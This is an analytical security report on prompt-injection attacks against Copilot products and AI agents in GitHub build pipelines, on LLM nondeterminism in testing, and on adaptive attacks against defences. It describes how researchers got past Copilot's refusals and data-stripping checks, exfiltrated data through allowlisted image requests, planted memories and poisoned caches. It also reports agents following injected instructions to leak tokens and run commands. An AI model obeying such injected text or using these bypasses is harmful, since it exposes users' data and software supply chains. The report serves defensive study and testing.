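Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-42824, appeared on 4 June, eleven days before Varonis published the details. It rates the flaw as critical but scores it only 6.5, which reflects the need for a click. It states that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and that nobody had exploited it. The advisory classifies the fault as command injection, a failure to neutralise special elements in a command. This description fits the image markup, which contains special characters, better than the rest of the prompt, since a sentence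 asking Copilot to search for an email contains no special elements.

### Reprompt and CoSnitch in the consumer version

Varonis had already attacked Copilot Personal, the version for private users, by using a web address as a prompt. It reported the attack in August 2025, and Microsoft fixed the vulnerability in January 2026. *Reprompt* (Varonis, 2026) describes two safeguards the researchers had to overcome. Copilot usually refused to fetch a web address without a good reason, and it could remove sensitive data from an address before fetching it.

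The researchers got past Copilot's refusals by disguising the prompt as a puzzle. The safeguard that removed data covered only the first request, so they told Copilot to do everything twice. In their test, the safeguard removed a secret phrase from the first request but not from the second. Varonis suspects that Microsoft limited the check to save time. Once Copilot had contacted the attacker's server, the server could reply with further instructions, so inspecting the original link would not have revealed what the attacker would take.

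Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot. But Varonis later found, to its surprise, that the same entry point, a prompt inside a web address, worked in Enterprise Search, where companies expect stronger protection.

CoSnitch was the last to become public, on 18 August 2026. Varonis had reported it in December 2025, while Reprompt was still unfixed, and Microsoft took about eight months to ship the patches. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), text in a Copilot URL normally filled the input box, and the user had to press Enter to send it. An undocumented setting in the same URL sent the prompt automatically. The researchers learned of this setting from a Copilot response about why automatic sending was impossible.

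The prompt could then make Copilot search services that the user had connected to it, such as a Gmail account. Users grant this access expecting Copilot to use it when they ask. The data left through Copilot's own function for reading web pages, which runs on Microsoft's side, so a CSP in the browser could not have stopped it. In a separate test, the user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, and the page planted an instruction in Copilot's long-term memory. The instruction would survive a password change and stay active until the user found and deleted it.

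Varonis found no sign that anyone had abused CoSnitch. Microsoft has not disclosed how it fixed the flaw. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* speculates that Microsoft told Copilot to stop explaining its safeguards. That change alone would only make the next undocumented setting harder to find.

Links that contain prompts are already common. Microsoft's security researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, written to plant advertising in an assistant's memory. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The senders were real businesses, and the researchers reported no data theft, but a thief could use the same kind of link.

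### Why fixing one chain did not prevent the next

The dates only partly support The Next Web's conclusion that each attack got past protections the previous fix should have established. Microsoft already knew about CoSnitch when it fixed Reprompt, and both affected a different product from EchoLeak and SearchLeak. A simpler explanation is that each fix closed one route but left the conditions that made such routes worth finding. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, names three such conditions: access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Willison had seen the same kind of theft in a dozen products before EchoLeak, though the earlier versions needed a click.

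Microsoft disputes that it repairs only single routes. A month after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft (2025) wrote that it looks beyond each reported flaw to the general class, "including variants". As an example, it cited an earlier leak through images that the researcher Johann Rehberger had found and that Microsoft had then blocked deterministically. It also said that it designs its systems expecting some injections to succeed. This principle is right, but EchoLeak and SearchLeak show how hard it is to apply. In both cases, the injection succeeded and data then left through an image request.

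Ravia had published the allowlist with the account of EchoLeak, so it was the obvious place to look for variants. Without duplicates it has 29 entries, and 11 of them allow every subdomain of a site, including services that a team with no connection to Copilot may add in the future. One of the 11 is Bing, which Varonis used a year later. Perhaps Microsoft checked the list after EchoLeak and overlooked Bing's image search.

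People who write allowlists tend to ask whether they trust a site's owner, and Bing and Teams would pass that test. Checking whether anything on the site will fetch an address that a visitor supplies would have caught both. One such service in effect adds the whole internet to the list, so Varonis advises security teams to review their allowlists for it. A re-assessment needs to record, for each entry, that nothing on the site forwards requests in this way, and somebody has to check this again when the site changes.

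A better list would still cover only one page. Copilot Cowork, a newer agent that carries out tasks across the suite, is supposed to ask permission before sending an email or a Teams message. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that it did not ask when the recipient was the user. Such a message could leak files even though it went only to the user, because it could contain an image from an outside server. When the user opened the message in Teams, the image request carried links with which anyone could download the user's files. The attack started from an instruction file that the user had found online and uploaded, and it worked in all five trials.

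PromptArmor, which sells monitoring for AI products, published this in May 2026 and described it as a risk of the design. On 24 June it reported a separate way to escape Cowork's sandbox. PromptArmor says Microsoft had fixed that escape by 19 August.

| Attack | Product | Made public | Way in | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | June 2025 | Email | Image request through Teams |
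| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | January 2026 | Link | Copilot's own web requests |
| Cowork messages | Copilot Cowork | May 2026 | Uploaded instruction file | Image in a message to the user |
| SearchLeak | Copilot Enterprise Search | June 2026 | Link | Image request through Bing |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | August 2026 | Link | Copilot's own web requests |

### Separating content by source

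Microsoft can fix individual flaws on its servers without any action by customers, and these fixes rarely remove a feature. As far as anyone knows, criminals had not used any of the first four named attacks before Microsoft fixed them. But this approach fails if the defender misses even one route that an attacker can use.

Reddy and Gujral instead propose changes to the design, mainly keeping material from different sources apart. Copilot would answer from internal documents by default and include outside mail only when the user asks for it. They argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if mail from unknown senders never contributes to answers about internal projects. A weaker version only puts tags around outside text and has the same limits as the markers in the NCSC's recruitment example.

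They also include a table predicting which steps of EchoLeak each proposal would stop. They ran no experiments to test these predictions, which do not always agree with the rest of the paper. The table shows separation by source failing against the final theft, which seems to conflict with the claim that it would defeat EchoLeak by design. The proposals they expect to stop the theft mostly act where data leaves the system. Examples are a stricter CSP without wildcards and a server that delivers images only from addresses carrying a valid signature, which an attacker's address would lack. Either could also have blocked SearchLeak's image request, provided no permitted service forwarded it.

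Separating text by source would have helped less against SearchLeak than against EchoLeak. The attacker's text arrived as the user's own query, so a system that sorted only emails and documents by sender would have given it the highest trust. To catch the attack, the host software would have to record that the query came from a link and not from the keyboard. In its account of Reprompt, Varonis similarly advises vendors to treat text from web addresses as untrusted throughout the process. Requiring the user to press Enter is an easy first step, although CoSnitch bypassed it.

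Microsoft's researchers have gone further with FIDES, which labels data and enforces rules about where it may go, a technique called information-flow control. All designs of this kind make the assistant somewhat less useful, because office work constantly mixes sources. For example, an employee who asks whether a supplier's offer fits the budget needs an answer that draws on both the supplier's email and the internal spreadsheet.

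For such questions, the host software could let the sources mix but stop data from leaving, by showing the answer as plain text without images or links and blocking web requests until the task is over. That would have prevented the thefts described here even if the model had followed every injected instruction. The supplier's email could still change the answer, for instance by making a poor offer look good.

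## Software build pipelines with AI agents that read public messages

Copilot acts for one employee at a time, whereas a build pipeline, the automated system that tests a program's code and publishes new releases, serves everyone who has installed the program. To publish, the pipeline needs credentials for the online registry that supplies updates. These are usually tokens, long secret strings that work like passwords. Anyone who obtains one can send their own code to all those users as a routine update.

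Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub and run their pipelines on its GitHub Actions service. Maintainers describe each automated job in a file, and GitHub runs the job on a temporary machine when a chosen event occurs. The event can be a time of day, a change to the code or a new issue, which is a bug report or request that anyone can post.

### Public text before AI agents

People normally read these issues, and the wording had no effect on the pipeline unless a script handled it badly. *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) describes such a case from December 2024. Attackers proposed a change to Ultralytics's computer vision library and hid a command in the name of their branch, the separate copy of the code that contained the change. A job pasted the name into a line of shell code and ran it. Four releases containing a cryptocurrency-mining program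 reached users.

Attackers still look for scripts of this kind. On 1 September 2026, somebody posted at least 83 messages with hidden commands to 61 public projects, according to *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026). The security company Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases.

The usual fix is to put the public text in an environment variable, which the shell treats as a value and does not execute. This protects a script in roughly the way a parameterised query protects a database. A reviewer who had checked for this could reasonably approve a job that handled public text.

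### PromptPwnd

Maintainers of busy projects have begun to use AI agents to label issues, summarise them and draft replies. *PromptPwnd* (Daelman, Aikido Security, December 2025) reports vulnerable jobs on GitHub Actions and on GitLab, a competing service, that used Google's Gemini CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's AI Inference. Each job copied public text into the prompt of a model that had access to tools and credentials.

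Google's Gemini CLI project was one of them. Its developers had put the title and text of each issue in environment variables, as the older advice recommends. This kept the shell from executing the text, but the job then added it to the prompt, where the model could follow any instructions in it. The agent could run only four commands, but one of them edited issues. In Aikido's test, a planted instruction made the agent copy its secret tokens into the public text of the issue. The researchers used test credentials and a private copy of the project, so they exposed no real secrets. Google fixed the flaw within four days of the report.

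Daelman says at least five Fortune 500 companies are affected, without naming them, and expects there are many more. Aikido had confirmed a working attack for only some of the jobs it found, and some of the others could be attacked only by someone who already had rights in the project. Aikido sells a scanner for this kind of flaw.

By default, Anthropic's and OpenAI's components for GitHub Actions run only when the person who triggers them has permission to change the project's code, but a maintainer can remove this restriction with one setting. An agent that answers the public needs that setting, and Daelman found that using it with Anthropic's component almost always allowed an attacker to steal a privileged token. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* adds that Google's and GitHub's components had no such check. Projects that exempted bots from the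 check could also admit strangers, because it looked only at the account's name. OpenAI changed its code in response, and Anthropic clarified its documentation.

### Cline's issue handler

Cline makes a coding assistant with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025, 17 days after Aikido's publication, Cline's maintainers added a Claude agent that examined every new issue. Any GitHub user could trigger the agent, and it could run shell commands.

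The maintainers had limited the job's permissions. Its GitHub token allowed it to read the code and write to issues but not to change the code, and the release credentials belonged to other jobs. The only secret the agent could access directly was the API key billed for its use of Claude. Judging by this access alone, an attacker could have run up a bill and vandalised some issues.

The list did not cover the cache, a shared store of downloaded libraries that lets later jobs start faster. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains that any job on a project's main branch could write to the cache, even one that did not use caching. A nightly job loaded libraries from it, then built and published a preview version of Cline. An attacker who controlled the issue agent could replace the cached libraries, and the nightly job would then run the attacker's code with access to the release tokens.

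GitHub does not let a job overwrite a stored entry, but it discards old entries when the store is full. It did this once a day until 20 November 2025, when it began doing so immediately. This made it much easier to get an entry discarded and replaced. Cline's maintainers added their agent a month later, so GitHub's change had already weakened a protection they were relying on.

Separate tokens for preview and full releases would still have limited the damage. Cline used separate jobs for the two, but the preview tokens could also publish full releases. Two of the registries tie a token to a publisher rather than to a single product, and on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, Cline used the same package for both versions. Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve full releases, but this approval was part of Cline's own release process, which somebody with a stolen token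 could bypass.

### What Khan demonstrated and what an attacker did

Khan tested the first part of this route in a copy of Cline's project. The model ran the planted command in every attempt, although Khan does not say how many there were. The remaining steps followed from Cline's job files and Khan's earlier research on caches. Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times, but Cline did not act. On 9 February Khan published the details, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

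Someone else had already used the flaw. Between 31 January and 3 February, the nightly job failed several times in a way typical of a tampered cache. Bargury (2026, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*) later recovered a deleted issue from a public archive. An unknown account had posted it on 28 January, with a prompt injection in the title that resembled Khan's tests. The same account had tried the older branch-name attack on another company's test project the day before. Khan's test copy had been public, and Bargury thinks the attacker probably found the injection there.

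On 10 February an anonymous sender told Khan that they held working Cline credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced all its tokens. But its staff had deleted the wrong npm token. They had checked their work on a management page that showed no active tokens, but Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that this page did not list the exposed one.

On 17 February, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only addition was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. According to OSV's advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), Cline released a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated the bad one at 11:30 a.m., so the bad version was available for about eight hours. The editor extensions, which most users have, were unaffected.

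*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports approximately 4,000 downloads. Neither Cline's account nor the advisory gives a number. Automated build systems also download packages, so fewer than 4,000 people may have received the unwanted program.

SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the token was stolen. There is still strong circumstantial evidence of a real attack. The planted issue, the failed nightly jobs and the anonymous message all fit Khan's route, and Cline's own account presents that route as the cause.

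The advisory rates the severity as low. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs agreed in The Hacker News (2026), because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install secretly, since it can have broad access to a machine, and Bargury calls the incident "as high as it gets". The harm seems to have been small, but only because the attacker chose a fairly harmless addition. The attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware to the same users.

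### A job that could not publish

The Cline job that handled public text could not publish, but it could leave files for another job that did. This hardly mattered while strangers could supply only text, and Cline's maintainers seem to have assumed that such a job was harmless if it could not publish. The AI agent allowed strangers' text to become commands, which Cline now calls "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

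The danger of the cache was also already known. According to Houwing, Khan had shown in 2024 that an attacker could use a job with a read-only token and no secrets to attack a release job through the cache. A re-assessment therefore has to trace everything the AI component's job can write, including temporary files, and identify which other jobs read it.

Testing the model in isolation would not reveal such connections. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) ran attacks in real GitHub projects created and deleted for each test. It then tried 69 possible attack routes in three well-known test suites that only simulate an agent's tools. Of the 14 routes that worked in reality, one suite missed ten and the other two missed all 14. One reason was that GitHub's standard step for fetching a project's code leaves a working token in a settings file, and the simulated machines had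 no such file.

### Later findings in 2026

In a July 2026 demonstration, researchers at Noma Security showed that an agent can do harm without reaching a release job. Levi's *GitLost* describes how an issue in an organisation's public project caused GitHub's own Agentic Workflows to reveal data from the organisation's private projects.

A finding from November resembles the Cline case more closely. OpenAI used a Codex agent, which anybody could trigger, to label issues in Codex's own public project. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) report gaining control of the publishing pipeline for the Codex package, which developers download millions of times a month.

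*Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* (Antipov, 2026) describes a more limited result. The researchers ran commands and extracted tokens in their own test environment, but they did not confirm that they could publish a malicious version. They also escaped the sandbox under a looser setting than OpenAI's public configuration. Even so, they extracted the tokens from the memory of the program that managed the job, not from the agent's own environment, so withholding secrets from an agent may not be enough if the secrets remain on the same machine.

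### Remedies

GitHub has since closed the route through the cache for most projects. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that a job outsiders can trigger may read the main branch's cache but can no longer write to it. GitHub also lets maintainers set cache access for each job. Cline went further and stopped using the cache in every job that handles release credentials. This makes builds slower but doesn't depend on GitHub classifying each event correctly.

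Khan recommends publishing previews as a separate package under a separate account, so that someone who steals the nightly job's token cannot release the main product. Cline has replaced permanent npm tokens with trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts a release from a named job that proves its identity with a short-lived credential. Plate warns that maintainers must also disable the old tokens. According to Likhith, earlier Cline releases had already used trusted publishing, but the forgotten token still worked.

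Trusted publishing also does not show that a build is free of tampering. Two of the four bad Ultralytics releases came from the project's own release job, which had loaded a tampered cache. An accurate record of where they were built would have wrongly reassured users.

The agent itself usually needs far fewer permissions. To label an issue, a model only has to return a word, which conventional code can check against a list of allowed labels before applying it. After the November report, OpenAI similarly replaced the agent with a call to a model that cannot run commands. Read access still needs limits, as the leak through GitHub's Agentic Workflows showed.

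Isbarov and colleagues measured the drawbacks of several protections, using nine attacks and five ordinary review tasks. They placed the attacks in proposed code changes, some of them in instruction files that the agent treated as if the project's owner had written them.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded (of 9) | Ordinary tasks that still worked (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| No GitHub token left on the machine | 6 | 5 |
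| Restricted tools | 5 | 4 |
| Instruction files removed | 3 | 4 |
| The three measures above together | 2 | 4 |
| Only trusted contributors | 0 | 4 |
| All four measures | 0 | 3 |

Leaving the token on the machine had no benefit in these tests, so there is little reason to do it. Restricting the agent to trusted contributors stopped all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders, but an agent meant to answer the public could no longer do so.

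Human approval works best at the registry, where an attacker would use a stolen token. In May 2026 npm introduced staged publishing, an optional step that holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor (GitHub, 2026). This would have stopped the package of 17 February. Since 28 July GitHub has also held suspicious jobs in public projects until a person with write access approves them (TechRepublic, *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*, 2026).

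A tampered release is harder to catch at the approval step when the maintainers planned the release. If asked to approve version 2.3.0, Cline's staff would have recognised that none of them had started it. But if a tampered cache had altered a scheduled build, the version number and source code would have looked normal. To notice the difference, someone would have had to compare the finished package with one built without the cache, and a project that publishes every night is unlikely to do that by hand.

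## One prompt run a thousand times: why tests of AI components do not repeat

In Khan's tests of the Cline attack, the model ran the planted command in every attempt, and PromptArmor's attack on Copilot Cowork worked in all five trials. A single success proves that an attack is possible. A test in which every attempt fails is harder to interpret, because an AI agent that ignores an injected instruction once may follow it on a later attempt.

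Tests of AI components do not repeat partly because the output is deliberately randomized. An LLM gives every possible next token a score, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 it always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

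### Eighty answers with random sampling switched off

A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes an experiment in which researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0, with answers of 1,000 tokens each. They received 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

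All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The other differences appeared later in the text.

Once two answers to the same prompt differ by a token, they rarely match again, because the model predicts each new token from all the tokens before it, including the one that differed. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured this by sending 350 requests to a smaller model, first one at a time and then at six per second. The two versions of an answer commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most pairs had almost no further stretch in common.

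Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. In the same way, an AI agent could refuse an injected instruction in one run and begin a tool call in another. If the rarer response appears in eight runs out of 1,000, a tester who runs the prompt once will almost certainly miss it.

### How a busy server changes an answer

GPUs, the chips that run most LLMs, divide work among many cores that finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab found that this is mostly not why the same prompt gives different outputs, although many engineers had blamed it. A GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time, and producing text with an LLM does not normally involve any operation that depends on which core finishes first.

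The variation starts with rounding. Computers store the numbers in these calculations with a limited number of digits, so each addition can lose a little accuracy. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 1, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1231 to 1230, then rounds 1234 to 1230 twice. If it adds the first pair and the last pair separately, it gets 1230 and 8, and rounds their sum of 1238 to 1240. The result therefore depends on the order of addition.

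An LLM's scores come from enormous numbers of such additions, which the GPU orders to save time. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *CoRun* with a chip that has two processors. If only one request is waiting, the chip splits that request's sum between the processors so that neither is idle, then combines the halves. If four requests are waiting, each processor can compute whole sums by itself. The order of additions therefore depends on how many requests the server is processing together (the batch size).

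Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The server would give the same answers if the same requests arrived together again, but a user cannot see or control the other requests. No text passes from one user to another. Other people's requests change only the rounding, which matters when two tokens have nearly equal scores.

How much this variation matters depends on what a test measures. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. With standard software, the wording of the solution changed on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, while the final answer changed on only 33 and 16. The first model's overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. A steady average is enough for comparing models, but it can hide changes in individual cases. Security testers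 need to know about those changes because an attacker can pick the case that works.

### Repeatable models and their cost

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by making the GPU add each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The fix slows processing because the GPU can no longer divide the work to suit the current load. In a separate test with 1,000 requests to a smaller model, standard software took 26 seconds, the first repeatable version took 55, and an improved version took 42.

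Two widely used open-source programs for running LLMs, vLLM and SGLang, soon offered repeatable modes. In September 2025, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang's mode and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. SGLang also made random sampling repeatable. The user supplies a number called a seed, which determines the random draws, so the same prompt and seed give the same answer even above temperature 0.

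Gond and colleagues found that making one request repeatable could slow down the others in its batch. SGLang produced 931 tokens per second for 11 simultaneous requests, but only 415 when one of the 11 had to be repeatable, because the whole batch then used the slower calculations. Their system generates text at full speed, then checks only the requests that need to be repeatable and discards tokens that fail the check. Zhao and colleagues' system instead fills empty places in the batch with dummy entries while the model writes its answers, to keep the batch size constant. It processed 15% to 324% more text in a given time than vLLM's repeatable mode.

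By November 2026, at least one experimental system could make results repeatable with little slowdown. Xin and colleagues keep the GPU's fast methods but decide in advance which ones it will use. After tuning for the expected traffic, their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in repeatable modes. The tuning has to fit the traffic. On one model, when the server received long documents, settings chosen for short conversations took about four times as long as the right settings. Some developers now plan for repeatability from the start, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes building it into that model's software with minimal loss of speed.

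vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as a beta version and lists the models on which it has been validated. The list is worth checking. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the complete sets of token scores that models produced under different conditions. On Llama 3.1 8B, which belongs to a series on the list, vLLM's repeatable mode passed every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, which is not on the list, the repeatable modes of both vLLM and SGLang failed some comparisons of every type. A small difference in scores need not change the chosen token, but these modes do not guarantee identical scores for every model.

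Even a working repeatable mode depends on the hardware and software setup. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results when the GPU model, software versions, number format and division of work between GPUs all stayed fixed. A test run on a company's development server may therefore give different results on a production server with newer chips.

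Customers who rent a model through an online service usually have less control. Anthropic's *Glossary* warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0. According to the programming site Real Python, Anthropic's service rejects every temperature except 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. In the forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a developer quotes an error message showing a similar restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. OpenAI promised only a best effort at repeatable outputs with its older seed setting, and Microsoft warns in its documentation that some variation is "not uncommon" even with matching seeds. Cohere promises that the same seed will give the same tokens, but adds that updates to the model may invalidate the seed.

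### Five reasons a test may not repeat

When a second run of a test gives a different result, the cause may be sampling or rounding, but the input or the model may also have changed.

| Reason | Example | What a tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The software draws a less likely token | Fix the seed if possible, or run the test many times |
| Numerical variation | A busier server rounds differently | Use a repeatable mode, or run the test many times |
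| Changed surrounding content | A search adds a different email to the prompt | Save the complete prompt and replay it |
| Silent model update | The provider changes the model behind a familiar name | Record version details and repeat a fixed set of tests |
| Different wording | An attacker adds a greeting to the same instruction | Test many wordings |

Only sampling and numerical variation are non-determinism in the strict sense. In the other three cases, either the input or the model is different, and a repeatable mode cannot remove that difference.

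A tester who types the same question again may not notice that the surrounding content has changed. EchoLeak, for example, worked only when Copilot's search retrieved the attacker's email. The prompt can also change with the current time. In October 2026 OpenAI added an optional setting to its Agents API that regularly reminds the model of the current time. The same update made the service compact long conversations in the background by default. To repeat a test of such an agent, a tester needs the complete text that reached the model, which the user interface may not show.

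A model update can be invisible in the same way. With its seed setting, OpenAI introduced a "fingerprint", a code that identifies the configuration behind an answer, and said that infrastructure updates might change it a few times a year. An announced update can also change more than a developer expects. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a developer who moves from Claude Opus 5 without specifying an effort level gets medium effort instead of high. Repeating a fixed set of tests after such a change can reveal new failures, but clean runs on the old model provide little evidence about the new one.

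Wording is the hardest of the five to deal with, because there is no natural limit to the number of ways a prompt can be phrased. An LLM receives two sentences with the same meaning as different sequences of tokens, and if it refuses one, it may not refuse the other.

### Calculating what repeated runs can show

For a fixed prompt, a tester can treat each run as having some probability p of failure. In a prompt injection test, p is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim under stated conditions. The probability that one run is clean is 1−p, and if the runs are independent, the probability that k runs are all clean is (1−p)^k. The probability of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

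1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attack has a 1% probability of causing a failure on each run, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 100 runs is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A tester who runs the attack 100 times therefore has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no failure.

| Failure probability per run | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
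| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The table also applies to attackers. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts may look minor in a laboratory, but someone who sends it to 10,000 employees should expect about ten successes.

Testers usually need to work backwards from a number of clean runs to the highest failure rate that could plausibly have produced them. The convention is to solve (1−p)^n = 0.05, which gives the failure rate p at which n clean runs in a row would happen only 5% of the time. For large n the answer is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%. After 3,000 it is about 0.1%, which still doesn't show that the rate is zero.

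For small n, the equation must be solved exactly. Five clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. By the same reasoning, five successful attacks out of five, as in PromptArmor's trials, suggest a success rate of at least 55%. A handful of runs can therefore show that a component is vulnerable, but they provide very little evidence that it is safe.

Both formulas assume that the runs are independent and that p stays the same. Runs in a single conversation are not independent, because earlier answers become part of later prompts. If the server behaves differently under daytime load, p may change too, and a test completed during one quiet night would miss the change. If the model is fully repeatable, 3,000 runs of one prompt provide no more information than a single run.

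Testers can easily make a similar mistake with a mixed set of tests. Suppose a tester writes 30 injected emails, runs each 100 times and sees no failures. The 3,000 runs are good evidence about those 30 emails. But if each email gives nearly the same result every time, the runs provide little more evidence about other emails than 30 single runs would, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on their failure rate. Even this bound holds only if the 30 emails are a random sample of the emails the agent will receive. Attackers do not choose their emails at random, and they can also learn from failed attempts.

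### Refusals that changed between runs

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested how often repeating a safety test changes its result. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four models that are small by current standards (7 to 12 billion parameters). Each model received every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another LLM classified each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

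Depending on the model, this label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. At temperature 1.0 alone, it differed across the five runs for 13% to 24% of them. It still differed for 5% to 12% at temperature 0, where the seed should have had no effect. One model gave identical text in all five runs at temperature 0 for 73% of the requests, and another did so for only 18%.

Some of these changes came from the judge, which gave different labels to identical responses in at least nine of the 81 cases where one model's label changed at temperature 0. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests whose label changed fell from 25% to 11%. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable group. They are less worrying than requests for help with hacking, which were steadier but still varied. The study therefore gives good evidence that refusals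 vary, but its headline figures overstate how often a model switches between refusing and helping with something dangerous. The study did not test prompt injection or larger models.

Larsen recommends running each request at least three times. For one of the models, the majority result of three runs matched the majority result of all 20 for 95% of requests. This is a sensible rule for finding out what a model usually does, but a security tester needs to know whether an attack ever works. An attack that fails in all three runs could still have a success rate of up to 63%. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model, at least one of the 20 responses complied fully. For half of these 454 combinations, Larsen estimated that an attacker would need no more than about two attempts on average.

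### Ordinary software varies too

Conventional programs also have "flaky" tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody has changed the code. The result may depend on the time of day, the speed of the network or the order in which two parallel tasks finish. Faults that depend on the order of tasks can be serious security holes, and the formulas above apply equally to them.

The objection is right about the statistics but leaves out what happens after a failure. A programmer who finds that two tasks can finish in the wrong order can force the right order, and a reviewer can then check the code and see why the fault will not return. Such variation is a defect in a design meant to behave consistently, but it is part of normal operation in an AI component that uses random sampling, and a reviewer cannot tell from the code which injected instructions the model will follow.

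The two kinds of variation can be hard to tell apart. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* (monishver11) describes a vLLM regression test that failed intermittently on one type of GPU, even at temperature 0 with the repeatable mode switched on. The causes the engineers first suspected included a bug in the conventional scheduling code and a failure of the repeatable mode. This is a reason for a re-assessment to test the conventional code around a model separately, with fixed model outputs, so that any variation left in that test has an ordinary cause.

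### Why a repeatable model would not be enough

Non-determinism makes testing difficult, and a fully repeatable model would help a great deal with diagnosis. A tester who found a successful attack could replay it exactly, remove one sentence at a time to see which mattered, and confirm that a fix had stopped it. With an unrepeatable model, an attack that fails after a fix may have failed by chance. Repeatability would also help after an incident, because investigators who had kept the full prompt and settings could reproduce what the agent did.

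But repeatability means only that the same input gives the same output. Under Qin and colleagues' formal definition, a system can be deterministic and still produce the wrong output every time. They also give a machine-checked proof that, under stated assumptions, neither the batch nor the way the server schedules and stores its work affects their system's token scores. Such a proof rules out numerical variation but does not show whether the model will follow instructions in a stranger's email. Neural networks in aircraft can likewise be fully repeatable and still need evidence of how they behave on inputs that nobody has tested.

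A repeatable model could make some attacks more reliable. With random sampling, a wording might work in 1% of attempts. If the model is repeatable and the seed is fixed, that wording either always works or never does. If the rest of the prompt was predictable, an attacker with a copy of the same model and settings could try thousands of wordings in private and send only one that was certain to succeed.

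Repeating a prompt on a fully repeatable model adds no information, so testers should use each run to try a new wording, a different seed or different surrounding content. If the model's output varies, they need many wordings and several runs of each. In either case, they should use the temperature and other settings of the finished product, because a clean result at temperature 0 is weak evidence about a product that runs at 1.0.

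## Prompt-injection defences tested again by attackers who adapt

If a prompt injection sent by email fails, a real attacker can rewrite it and try again. Security researchers call a test adaptive if the attacker changes tactics in response to the defence, and static if it uses only attacks written beforehand. Until late 2025, developers of prompt-injection defences mostly relied on static tests or weak automated attacks, and many reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

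### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 of these defences again, adapting their methods to each one. Ten are meant to stop prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model.

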